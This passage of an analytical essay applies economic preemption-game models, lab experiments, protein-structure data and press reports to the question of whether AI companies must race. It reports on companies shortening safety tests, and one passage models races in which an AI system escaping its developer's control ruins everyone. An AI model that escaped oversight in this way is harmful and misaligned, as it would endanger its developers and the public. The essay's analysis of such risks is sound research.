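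A firm that was certain of going first would adopt in about period 15. Its payoff, after costs and discounted to the start of the game, would be 35.8, and the second firm's would be 28.3. But the second firm can foresee this, and would rather adopt just before period 15 than come second. The first firm would then want to adopt just before that. The adoption date moves earlier step by step, and the earlier it gets, the more the first adopter pays for the technology.

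The unravelling stops at about period 7, when going first is worth only 28.3, the same as going second. Before then, a firm would do better to let its rival go first. One firm therefore adopts at about period 7 and the other at period 26.5, and both end up equally well off. Fudenberg and Tirole call this rent equalization, where a rent is what a firm earns beyond its costs.

If rivals are equally able to move, the race to be first uses up the entire advantage of being first, and the winner ends up with no more than the loser. A more valuable first place mostly makes them move earlier, which weakens the argument that a country or company must race because first place is so valuable. A leader with a real head start can do better, because it can wait until just before its rival would move.

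### When nobody rushes

*On the diffusion of new technology*, an earlier paper by Reinganum, models the same technology and the same reasons to wait and hurry, but without unravelling. Its two firms choose at the start when to adopt a cost-saving innovation, and they keep to those dates. With Steg's numbers, one firm would then adopt in period 15 and earn 35.8, and the other would adopt in period 26.5 and earn 28.3.

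The second firm would prefer the first one's place, but its rival will adopt in period 15 whatever happens, so adopting in period 14 would give it only one period alone. Going first would be worth about 22 at most, less than it earns by waiting. In Fudenberg and Tirole's game, a beaten firm delays its own adoption until period 26.5, which gives the winner a long time alone in the market. The incentive to rush therefore depends heavily on how soon the loser follows. If an AI follower answers a launch within weeks, the leader gets little time alone and so has little reason to launch early.

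Companies can't easily commit to a date in advance, as the firms in Reinganum's model do. They can announce a launch date, but they can also change it when a competitor moves, and the competitor knows this.

Fudenberg and Tirole found that firms may avoid the rush even when they are free to react, if the gain from being first is small enough. For example, in Steg's second set of numbers, each firm earns 0.6 a period before anyone adopts, and a firm that has the technology to itself earns 2.2 instead of 3. Adopting first therefore raises profit by 1.6 a period, about half as much as in the first set.

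A firm could now earn at most 41.0 by adopting first, in about period 23. If both firms wait until about period 35 and adopt together, each earns 41.9. Neither has a reason to adopt earlier, because by the later periods the other would follow immediately and the first firm would have no time as the only adopter.

But the rush also remains an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by departing from it alone. If each firm expects the other to rush, one of them adopts in about period 13 and both earn only 35.2. Fudenberg and Tirole thought firms would more plausibly settle on the outcome that is better for both, which Smirnov and Wait (2013), in *Innovation in a generalized timing game*, describe as a natural focal point. That seems a reasonable assumption for two firms that have competed quietly for years, but a less safe one for rivals whose executives and officials keep telling the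 public that they are in a race, since the outcome depends on what each side believes about the other.

### What copying does to the prize

One of the oldest preemption games is a duel, which Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011) mention in *Preemption Games with Private Information*. Two people approach each other with pistols, and both become more accurate over time. Each wants to wait for a better shot but doesn't want to be shot first.

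A version of the duel with prizes shows more clearly what copying does. Suppose two developers are each working on the same kind of AI system. A system deployed in month t works with probability t/10, up to month 10, when it is certain to work. The developer that deploys first gets the first prize if its system works and nothing if it fails. The other developer gets the second prize either way.

With prizes of 100 and 30, deploying first in month 9 is worth 90 on average, far more than 30, so each developer would move before the other. In month 3 a first deployment is worth 0.3 × 100 = 30, the same as coming second, and neither wants to go any earlier. In general, if the first prize is A and the second is B, with B no larger than A, the first deployment comes in month

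t = 10 × B/A.

Copying after deployment moves value from the first developer to the second. In the table, the total stays at 130 and only the split changes.

| First prize | Second prize | First deployment | Chance that it works | Each developer expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | Month 3 | 30% | 30 |
| 80 | 50 | Month 6.25 | 62.5% | 50 |
| 65 | 65 | Month 10 | 100% | 65 |

The more the second developer can copy, the longer both wait. In this model, copying also makes both better off, because it stops them from deploying systems that probably won't work. In reality, easy copying might also reduce the total value, since developers who expect to lose most of it may invest less.

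If the second developer to deploy gets a larger prize than the first, the race becomes a waiting game. Suppose the first gets 50 and the second gets 80. The system is ready in month 10, but each developer would rather the other went first, and each further month of waiting reduces each developer's payoff by 3. *Quick or Persistent?* (Steg and Thijssen, 2015) derives the rate at which each player gives in, which is the loss from waiting a little longer divided by the gain from being second. Here that is 3/30, or 10 per cent a month for each developer, so the first deployment comes five months late on average. The paper's own model is of two firms that can leave a shared market for a new one, and they can switch between rushing and waiting as the markets' prospects change.

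In *R&D Rivalry with Licensing or Imitation*, Katz and Shapiro (1987) model two firms competing to develop an innovation that the loser may later be able to license or imitate. Because the loser can benefit from the winner's discovery, the usual results about research races may no longer hold. They found that industry leaders tend to develop minor innovations, but major ones only if imitation is difficult.

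That prediction doesn't obviously fit AI. OpenAI developed reasoning models, and several competitors had their own within six months, yet the leading companies still spend enormous sums on the next advance. Perhaps a few months alone in the market are profitable enough, or perhaps these companies expect to reach something that followers can't copy. In either case, the reason to hurry comes from the part of the value that isn't lost to copying.

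### A shorter window and a smaller prize

People who make the act-now claim point out that erosion of the lead lets the follower move sooner, and they are right that this can force a leader to hurry. Take the prizes of 100 and 30 again, but suppose the follower has nothing to deploy until month 6. The leader then waits until just before month 6, when its system has almost a 60 per cent chance of working. If theft or a departing employee allows the follower to deploy from month 4, the leader has to deploy just before month 4, with a chance of about 40 per cent.

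But a follower that copies well before deployment will usually copy well afterwards. Suppose the same leaks also change the prizes to 80 and 50. Until month 6.25, coming second is now worth more than deploying first, so both developers wait until then, even though the follower could have moved in month 4. The leader deploys slightly later than it would have with the longer head start. It now expects 50 instead of almost 60, but this loss gives it no reason to deploy sooner.

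A lead that is expected to erode therefore gives its holder less time to move first and less to gain from doing so. The act-now claim accounts for only the first effect. Which effect is stronger depends on whether followers can copy the benefits of the move as easily as they copied the means of making it.

The shorter window matters more when a single early use has irreversible results. A patent is the standard commercial example. Weeds (2000), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, considers two identical firms competing for a prize that goes entirely to the first to act. Because waiting risks losing everything, one of them acts as soon as doing so is worth barely more than it costs. In the prize example, a second prize of zero would bring the first deployment forward to month 0, when the system has no chance of working.

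Customers who stay with the first product they try have a similar but milder effect. In one of Smirnov and Wait's examples, the first firm keeps a share of the market equal to

s = 1 − 0.5e^(−x/2),

where x is how long it was alone. If its rival enters at the same moment, they split the market equally. After one period alone the first firm keeps about 70 per cent, and after four periods about 93 per cent. But erosion reduces this advantage too, since a follower that arrives after half a period leaves the first firm with only 61 per cent.

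For states, the clearest example is an attack that stops the other side from following. A country that disabled its rival's computing clusters, as Aschenbrenner's footnote envisaged, would not have to worry about the rival copying what it did next. The expected erosion of its lead would then shorten the time it had to attack but hardly reduce what it stood to gain. The theory of preemption supports acting early in that case only if the attack would work and the rival would not retaliate in some other way, and neither condition depends on how quickly AI models spread.

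A lead can also end a race instead of speeding it up. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues show that under some conditions a firm with an arbitrarily small head start can keep its rivals out. The rivals have no hope of winning, so they don't compete, and the leader can take its time. This result depends on rivals being unable to leapfrog the leader. AI companies evidently can leapfrog each other, given the frequent changes at the top of Epoch AI's index, so a small lead at the frontier is unlikely to make the others give up.

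### What rivals know about each other

The firms in Fudenberg and Tirole's game know everything about each other, but in Hopenhayn and Squintani's version, two firms improve an invention in secret. Advances arrive at random, and each firm has to decide when to patent what it has. A firm benefits from patenting first, but it may make another improvement if it waits.

Each firm patents once its invention is good enough, and it lowers that standard over time because the risk of being beaten grows. Early on, its rival probably has little to patent, but later the rival has had time to make progress.

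If the firms could see each other's progress, each would patent a weaker invention for fear that the other was about to do so, which would make the other more afraid in turn. Secrecy slows this process because neither firm knows how close its rival is to patenting. Hopenhayn and Squintani conclude that firms may rush to patent less significant inventions when results are more likely to leak.

A leak of the method gives the rival part of the value, which weakens the motive to rush, but a leak about how far the rival has got strengthens that motive. AI companies learn a lot about one another's progress from public rankings, launches and gossip, often without learning how the work was done. If the theory applies to them, this gives them more reason to rush.

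Hopenhayn and Squintani also find that stronger patents can slow firms down. A stronger patent lets a firm keep more of an invention's value, which should make being first more attractive. But it is also worth more on a better invention, so it increases the reward for waiting. This second effect is larger when research is expensive enough compared with turning an invention into a product. In that case, easier copying could speed firms up. The prize example leaves this out because its prizes stay the same however long the developers work.

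Hendricks considers a different kind of ignorance, in which each firm knows its own type but not its rival's. An innovator can adopt first, while an imitator can adopt only after another firm has. Even a small chance that the rival is an imitator is enough to stop the fear of being beaten from pushing adoption ever earlier.

To see why, suppose that innovators were certain to adopt at the earliest date in the standard game, period 7 in Steg's numbers. If a firm let that date pass, its rival would conclude that it was an imitator and posed no threat, and would wait for the best date, period 15. An innovator could exploit this by pretending to be an imitator. Certain adoption in period 7 therefore can't be an equilibrium, and innovators all wait for a while before any of them adopts.

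Hendricks gives a simple approximation of how long they wait. Measure the values of going first and of coming second from the earliest date at which they are equal, and suppose that they then rise in straight lines with slopes a and b, where a is larger. If each firm thinks there is a probability q that its rival is an imitator, innovators hold back for a fraction

q^((a − b)/a)

of the time between the earliest date and the best one. If b is half of a, this is the square root of q. A 5 per cent chance that the rival is an imitator then makes innovators hold back for about 22 per cent of the time, and a 25 per cent chance for half of it. Hendricks cites experiments with a similar game in which people seldom moved at the first opportunity.

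American beliefs about China are directly relevant to q. If Chinese companies could only copy, they would all be imitators in this sense, and an American leader would have no reason to rush because of them. The more original research they do, the stronger the leader's reason to rush. The rivals that could beat an American company to a new capability are mainly other American companies.

### Uncertain value and more than two rivals

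Waiting has another benefit when nobody knows what a technology will be worth. A firm that can't undo its investment may do better to wait and see, even if investing now would make a profit. Weeds starts with a single firm that can pay K to begin a research project. The value of the patent it hopes to win moves up and down at random. If the patent's value isn't expected to grow, the firm should start only when the project is worth

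K × β/(β − 1), where β = ½ + √(¼ + 2r/σ²),

r is the interest rate and σ measures how much the value fluctuates. With r at 4 per cent a year and σ at 20 per cent, β is 2, so the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. If a rival could take the whole patent simply by starting first, the firm would have to start as soon as the project was worth slightly more than its cost.

In Weeds' full model, however, discoveries arrive at random, so a firm that starts research second can still win. As a result, either one firm starts early to get ahead and the other follows later, or both wait longer than a firm with no competitor would, because each knows that starting would set off a race.

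AI development has some of the features that produce this second pattern. A company that starts later can still overtake, and no company can be sure what the next generation of models will earn. But the pattern requires that no race has begun. In Weeds' model, firms hold back before they have invested anything, whereas the leading AI companies are already spending as much as they can. Her result may be more relevant to a new and risky use of AI that nobody has tried yet.

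More uncertainty doesn't always delay adoption. *Networks, Options and Preemption* (Mason and Weeds, 2000) adds a benefit that each firm gets when the other adopts too, for instance because customers get used to buying online. This makes adopting together more attractive. But if the benefit is large and the firms still adopt in sequence, a little extra uncertainty can bring the first adoption forward.

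With three or more firms, there are also more adoption dates to compete for. Reinganum (1981) found in *Market Structure and the Diffusion of New Technology* that even a large number of identical firms would adopt one after another if each adoption made the next less valuable. Her model again assumes that firms commit to their dates in advance. When firms can react to one another, Fudenberg and Tirole's rent equalization does not hold in general for more than two firms.

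In *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games*, Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2014) explain how competition to adopt early can remove the motive to be first. Suppose there are three firms, and being second is much better than being third. Competition for second place pushes the second adoption to an early date, when the technology is still expensive. To have the market to itself, a firm would have to adopt even earlier and pay even more. If having the market to itself isn't much more profitable than sharing it with one rival, no firm will do so, and the first two adopt at the same time.

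Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler show that competition alone can cause such clusters, which economists have often taken as a sign that firms learn from one another or benefit from each other's adoption. DeepSeek and Moonshot released their reasoning models R1 and Kimi k1.5 on the same day in January 2025, but an outsider can't tell from the date alone whether they were racing each other, reacting to OpenAI or happened to be ready at the same time.

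## Evidence that rivals move too early

To find out whether rivals make someone hurry, researchers need to know when the same person would have moved without a rival. Nobody can observe this for AI companies, because they always have rivals. Economists can remove the rival in a laboratory experiment, and the public records in one field of biology are detailed enough to allow a similar comparison.

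### Investing with and without rivals

In *Preemption Games*, Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2010) paid students to choose when to invest, sometimes alone and sometimes against two rivals. Their 2008 working paper describes the experiment more fully, though a few of its figures changed before publication.

A line on each student's screen showed the value of an investment. The value started each round at 50 points and tended to rise, but it jumped up and down at random, and the investment could disappear without warning. The computer gave each student a secret cost of investing, between 50 and 80 points, and a student who invested in time received the current value minus that cost. The 72 students played ten rounds alone and then 25 rounds in groups of three, in which only the first to invest received a payoff. Half of the students played a version in which waiting was more profitable.

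In theory, a student with a cost of 60 and no rivals should wait until the investment is worth 90 points, or 108 in the more patient version. With n rivals, the student should invest at roughly

V = (nC + 80) / (n + 1),

where C is the student's own cost and 80 is the highest cost a rival could have. One rival brings the figure down to 70 and two bring it down to about 67, which leaves a profit of 7 points instead of 30 or more.

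When the students played alone, the median investment came at about 80 points in one version and 87 in the other. In groups of three, it came at 66 or 67, close to what the theory predicts. But students playing alone invested sooner than the theory predicts, so adding rivals made less difference than predicted.

Competition also made the students ignore good reasons to wait. When they played alone, they waited longer in the version that rewarded patience, but when they played in groups, there was no detectable difference in waiting time between the two versions. If AI companies behave the same way, evidence that a model would be much better after two more months of work may hardly affect its release date.

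The students hurried more as they gained experience. On the fitted trend, their profit margin fell from about 7 points in the first competitive round to a little over 4 in the last, and from about 8 to under 3 in the patient version. A fixed margin of 7.5 would have earned the most against the way the others played, so by the end many were probably investing earlier than was good for them. In the patient version, students still invested earlier after the competition ended, at an average of about 79 points when they played alone again, compared with about 96 in their first rounds alone.

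A low cost is a kind of lead in this game. According to the formula, a student with a cost of 50 can wait for a profit of 10 points, while one with a cost of 74 has to settle for 2. The students with the lowest cost in their group won about 80 per cent of the time. But they didn't clearly use their advantage to wait longer, because students tended to ask for about the same margin whatever their cost. The theory fits better if decisions with more money at stake are given more weight.

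The losers in this game get nothing, and nobody can copy the winner. The experiment therefore represents a patent race fairly well, but it is a poor guide to an AI launch that competitors can match within months.

### Hurried protein structures

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used this field to study whether competition makes research worse. Teams upload their results to a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, which checks them against fixed technical criteria. Hill and Stein combined three of these criteria into a quality index: how much detail the X-ray data can show, how well the team's model predicts data the team had set aside, and how many implausible angles the model contains. These scores don't depend on how persuasively the team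 writes its paper.

They started with 128,876 structures from 1971 to 2018. To focus on original discoveries, they kept only the first structure of each protein, and only if it came from a project with a single structure.

Hill and Stein counted a protein as contested if a second team had already uploaded the same or a very similar structure when the first team's became public. The archive normally releases everything within a year, so the losers appear in the data even if they never publish. But the method misses teams that gave up before uploading anything, and it doesn't measure how much competition the winners expected. For their main comparison, Hill and Stein therefore used each protein's scientific potential, which they estimated by predicting its citations from facts known in advance, such as how many papers already discussed it.

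Proteins at the 90th percentile of this ranking of potential were 4 percentage points, or 60 per cent, more likely to be contested than those at the 10th. Teams finished their structures more than two months sooner, and the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If quality scores follow a bell curve, a drop of that size is enough to move an average structure into the bottom quarter. The figure for speed is less certain because it leaves out the time spent growing protein crystals, which can be the slowest step.

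Important proteins may be harder to work on, but that doesn't seem to fully explain the lower quality of work on them. Hill and Stein first adjusted for each protein's size and weight, which made little difference. They then looked at government-funded structural genomics groups, whose job is to map a wide variety of proteins. These groups have less to gain from being first, because only about 20 per cent of their structures ever appear in a journal, against more than 80 per cent of other scientists' structures. As proteins' potential rose, quality fell less steeply in these groups than among other scientists. If difficulty alone were the cause, it should have fallen just as steeply in both.

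Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment in which they described projects to researchers from several fields and randomly varied how much competition each project seemed to face. Researchers who thought a project was very competitive said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. The survey tests whether competition causes rushed work more directly than the archive can, but it records what researchers expect to do rather than what they do.

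Later teams eventually recovered most of the lost quality by solving the same proteins again, which usually took an entirely new experiment costing about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that the total cost since 1971 is between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion, and argue that it would have been cheaper for the first team to slow down.

*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023), an earlier study of the same archive, found that teams that lost a race were only 2.6 per cent less likely to publish, although the winners got more attention. So people rush even when the loser keeps much of the reward. In this respect the biologists are more like AI companies than the students are, since an AI follower can also earn money from a product that someone else launched first.

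But biologists work in secret until they publish, while AI companies can follow one another's progress through launches and public rankings. There is also no archive that scores how carefully AI companies test their models, so nobody can repeat the study on those companies.

### A framed AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han asked people online to act as companies in a technology race. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, provided some of the funding. Of 471 people recruited, 340 finished. The main analysis uses the choices of 338 players in 172 pairs.

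In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and earned more points immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and a tie split the prize. But a winner who had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version.

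The table shows the points a player can expect on average from making the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe opponent | Safe against an Unsafe opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

If these are the only two strategies, Unsafe is the better choice at 10 per cent whatever the opponent does. At 60 and 90 per cent, a player does best by matching the opponent's choice, and both players are much better off when both choose Safe.

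Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two predictions in advance, and neither held up. They expected more caution at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60, but after the first round players chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time in both versions. The share was 64 per cent in the 10 per cent version, which they added later. (One caption in the paper gives the opposite order, apparently by mistake.)

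The researchers also expected people's attitudes to risk to affect how often they chose Unsafe. Before the race, each participant picked one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70. This choice did not predict how people played. This suggests that putting more cautious people in charge of a race might not make it much safer, although choosing between small gambles is a rough measure of caution.

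The other findings come from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han decided on after seeing these results. The clearest is that players copied their opponents. In the simpler of these analyses, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. Copying makes sense given the payoffs, and it needn't come from fear. Some AI companies' written safety rules similarly let them relax a safeguard if a competitor does without it.

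Even this result depends on the statistical method. The analysis planned in advance allows for some pairs taking more risks than others throughout. In that analysis, the effect of the opponent's choice on a player who had just chosen Safe shrinks to an odds ratio of about 1.3 and narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.057).

The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker still. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This was barely significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, with those further ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again. One problem is that a player can get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than the opponent, so leaders have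 by definition taken more risks.

Even if the title is right, it is about followers. A leader that is less tempted by risk because it is ahead doesn't need to keep moving at full speed, so the result counts slightly against the claim that it must. The copying is more relevant to leaders because it didn't clearly depend on who was ahead. A leader might cut corners because a follower did, even if its lead hadn't shrunk.

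The experiment can't show how much of the risk-taking was due to competition, because every participant had a rival. Players also couldn't copy each other's technology, which is how followers in real races do much of their catching up. And a setback hurt only the winner, while a dangerous AI model could hurt people who never entered the race.

### What AI companies have done

The evidence about the companies themselves comes mostly from press reports and public statements. Unhappy employees tell journalists about rushed tests, but a company's decision to wait a month goes unreported. So these cases show that some companies react to rivals, but not how often.

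The best-known report of shortened testing came from the Financial Times in April 2025. Citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, it reported that the company now gave staff and outside groups days instead of months to evaluate new models. GPT-4's testers had six months, while some of o3's had less than a week. The article linked the change to competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness.

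Automation can save time without making tests worse, but shorter tests could miss dangerous capabilities that take longer to find. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

OpenAI has also said publicly that it would move sooner because of a rival. On 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, Sam Altman praised the model on X and added, "we will pull up some releases". He didn't say which ones, and although OpenAI released o3-mini four days later, he had announced that model's approximate date before R1 came out. The statement is good evidence that a leader wanted to react to a follower, but we can infer little from it about how much earlier OpenAI released its models.

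In December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 had done well in public rankings, Altman declared a "code red" inside OpenAI. The Verge reported that the company had brought forward the release of GPT-5.2, which had been planned for later in the month. The model came out on 11 December. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said it had been in development for many months and that the code red was not the reason for releasing it that week. If The Verge was right, OpenAI released the model days or weeks earlier than planned.

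Some changes in release timing are too small to affect safety. On 5 February 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a new coding model. According to TechCrunch, they had planned to launch at the same time, but Anthropic launched 15 minutes early.

A company may also try to release a model sooner and fail. Reuters reported in February 2025 that DeepSeek had planned to release R2, the successor to R1, in early May but now wanted to release it sooner. DeepSeek did not release R2 that year. The Information later reported that the company's chief executive was unhappy with the model's performance.

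Other companies have waited despite competition. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed its first open-weight language model in years, days before the planned launch. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the company needed more time for safety tests because it could not take the weights back once they were public. Moonshot released its own open-weight model, Kimi K2, on the day he announced the delay. OpenAI released its model on 5 August, about three weeks late.

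In 2026, Anthropic gave only selected partners early access to Mythos Preview. This delayed the launch for most customers, but Anthropic could keep using the model itself in the meantime. A company that can benefit from a model in private has less to lose by waiting than the students did, because they earned nothing until they invested.

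## Racing when haste endangers everyone

A company that moves too early in a preemption game overpays for its technology or launches something that doesn't work, but its rivals don't suffer for it. An AI system that escaped its developer's control could ruin the leader, its rivals and the public. A leader then has to weigh the gains from speed against the chance of losing everything, and its rivals' haste endangers it as much as its own does. Several economists and political scientists have modelled races like this. Nobody has measured the quantities in their models, so the numbers are illustrations of the reasoning, not estimates of how dangerous AI is.

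### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

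Each team values its own working AI at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's working AI at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team wins, and its lead over the next team, Δ, determines how careful it can be. It chooses

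s = Δ/e,

or complete safety if Δ is at least e. The next team could still win by lowering its own safety to s − Δ, but the added risk would cancel out the gain. At an enmity of 1, a leader with a lead of 0.3 accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster. If its lead shrinks to 0.1, it accepts 90 per cent. At an enmity of 0.3, a lead of 0.3 is enough for complete safety.

A shrinking lead makes this leader hurry, as the keep-moving claim predicts. But the leader would be much better off if every team took full precautions, because it would still win.

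The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with μ = 2, so that capability can vary twice as much as safety.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if teams know no capabilities | If each knows only its own | If all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger, while shared stakes reduce it. But adding teams can reduce the danger when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, weak teams are the ones that take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors.

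In this model, the risk is lowest when teams know nobody's capabilities, including their own, because a team has most reason to cut corners when it knows that it is weak or that a rival is close. But teams that know their rivals' capabilities as well as their own can be safer than teams that know only their own. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 1, the risk is 42 per cent if they know each other's capabilities and 56 per cent if each knows only its own.

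*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states racing for a dangerous military technology. A state that learns about its rival may compete less if it finds that they are far apart, or drastically reduce safety to win if it finds that they are close. In the model, public information is usually less risky than private information, and races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of victory. If both governments believe that a lead of months would be decisive, that belief may itself make them take more risks.

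*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spreading the same total over more firms shifts resources towards speed and raises the risk of disaster. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. A firm that drops out is still exposed to a disaster caused by another firm, which helps explain why.

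Giving each firm more resources always brings forward the expected arrival of artificial general intelligence, but the effect on the risk of disaster reverses at the critical size. More computing power for a leader could therefore make the race safer in one market and more dangerous in another.

### When catching up makes a race safer

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a preliminary draft, found that a larger lead doesn't always make a race safer. In its model, two states gradually learn about a technology. At each step, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. Deploying the most powerful version gives a state the best chance of winning but also the highest risk of causing a disaster, which both states consider worse than losing.

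If the states are only moderately hostile, or the follower is weak, the follower doesn't use the risky technology until it has caught up, so the race is safer while the leader stays ahead. But if the states are more hostile and the follower is fairly capable, it cuts corners because that is its only chance of winning. Once it catches up, it has less reason to do so and the danger falls. A country that keeps such a follower just behind it may therefore be in more danger than one that loses its lead. The online experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han only weakly supports the idea that falling behind makes people reckless.

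Making the technology safer can also make disaster more likely. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, with fairly low enmity, the follower can hold back if deploying its most powerful version carries more than about a 17 per cent risk of disaster. Below that level, both states always deploy the most powerful version they have. Lowering the risk from just above 17 per cent to just below it therefore makes an eventual disaster more likely. Further safety improvements reduce the danger again.

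### Two firms that can slow down

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Drew Fudenberg, who helped develop the standard preemption model, and the economist Andrew Koh asked when two AI firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention. They published the paper in September 2026, the same month Dario Amodei called for the industry to pace frontier AI development.

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. No disaster can happen while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. While that firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits.

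The hazard, the rate at which disasters occur, can stay constant above the threshold or rise with the distance above it. The danger comes from what the firms have already built, so it continues during a pause until safety catches up.

Until a disaster happens, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profit at the rate

exp(αA − βB).

A firm gains from its own progress (α) and loses from its rival's (β). Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance by the same amount.

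Suppose that the firms start level on the threshold and that the hazard above it is a constant λ. If both pace, they advance at speed g and stay on the threshold. Their profits grow at the rate g(α − β), with no danger. At a discount rate of r, those profits are worth

P = 1 / (r − g(α − β))

times the current annual profit. If both race, profits grow at the faster rate α − β, but the hazard reduces the value of future profits just as extra discounting would:

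R = 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ).

P is larger than R if its denominator is smaller, which means

r − g(α − β) < r − (α − β) + λ.

This simplifies to

λ > (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the extra growth both firms get by racing; the discount rate cancels out. With g = 0.5 and α − β = 0.2, racing adds 10 percentage points a year to profit growth, so joint pacing pays more once the hazard exceeds 10 per cent a year.

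That calculation compares both firms pacing with both firms racing. It doesn't show which either firm would choose, because neither controls the other's speed. Fudenberg and Koh therefore looked for equilibria in which each firm responds to the current capabilities and safety threshold, and they found three regions. The table gives values as multiples of current annual profit, using α = 0.5, β = 0.3, g = 0.5 and r = 0.3.

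| Hazard | Value if both pace | Value if both race | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 5.0 | 6.7 | Only racing |
| 15% a year | 5.0 | 4.0 | Racing or pacing |
| 30% a year | 5.0 | 2.5 | Only pacing |

If the hazard is constant, pacing can be an equilibrium when the hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β), the same 10 per cent as in the payoff comparison. Below that, either firm would do better by racing, whatever the other did. Racing remains an equilibrium up to a hazard of (1 − g)α, which is 25 per cent here. If the hazard rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh apply the same limits to an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the rising one.

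The two limits differ because a firm's loss from slowing down depends on whether its rival slows down too. When both slow down, each loses growth of (1 − g)α from its own slower progress but regains (1 − g)β from its rival's. A leader that slows down alone regains nothing. Between 10 and 25 per cent, both firms would be better off if both slowed down, but a firm that expects its rival to race regardless is better off racing too. An executive who says that a rival won't slow down may therefore be right, even though both firms would prefer to slow down together.

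### The leader's rule for pausing

When one firm is ahead in the pacing equilibrium, the follower races until it catches up. The leader races to a chosen distance above the safety threshold, then pauses until either the threshold or the follower reaches it. If the threshold reaches it first, the leader advances with the threshold at speed g until the follower draws level. If the follower reaches it first, both firms wait for the threshold. In either case the firms then pace together, and the leader has deliberately let its whole lead disappear.

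The chosen distance can be zero, in which case the leader pauses at once. If the hazard is constant, the leader either pauses at once or races forever. If safety is too far behind, waiting sacrifices too much growth and leaves the firms exposed for too long. At a hazard of 15 per cent in the example, two firms that are level would wait for safety only if it could catch up within about a year. A plan to let the frontier run far ahead of safety and pause later might therefore fail, because neither firm would want to pause by then.

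Now suppose the leader is exactly on the threshold with a six-month lead, and the hazard above the threshold is 15 per cent. If the leader slows to speed g and both firms pace once the follower has caught up, the leader's profits are worth about 4.4 times their current annual level. They are worth 4.0 times that level if it races, and only 3.7 times if it slows down but the follower keeps racing after catching up. The leader should therefore slow down only if it expects the follower to do the same after drawing level.

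A longer lead makes slowing down less attractive, because the leader has more to give up. In this example, the leader slows down if its lead is shorter than about 11 months and races if it is longer. A shrinking lead could therefore make the leader more willing to slow down. The opposite happens in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where the leader becomes less careful as its lead shrinks. Their race ends when one team wins, so the leader risks losing everything to a close rival. In Fudenberg and Koh's race, both firms keep earning money, and a large lead is valuable, but the leader would lose it by slowing down.

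Which model better describes AI depends partly on whether the race ends. The single-winner model deserves more weight for anyone who expects the first company with self-improving AI to pull away for good, but Fudenberg and Koh's seems more realistic if companies keep overtaking one another and selling their AI systems.

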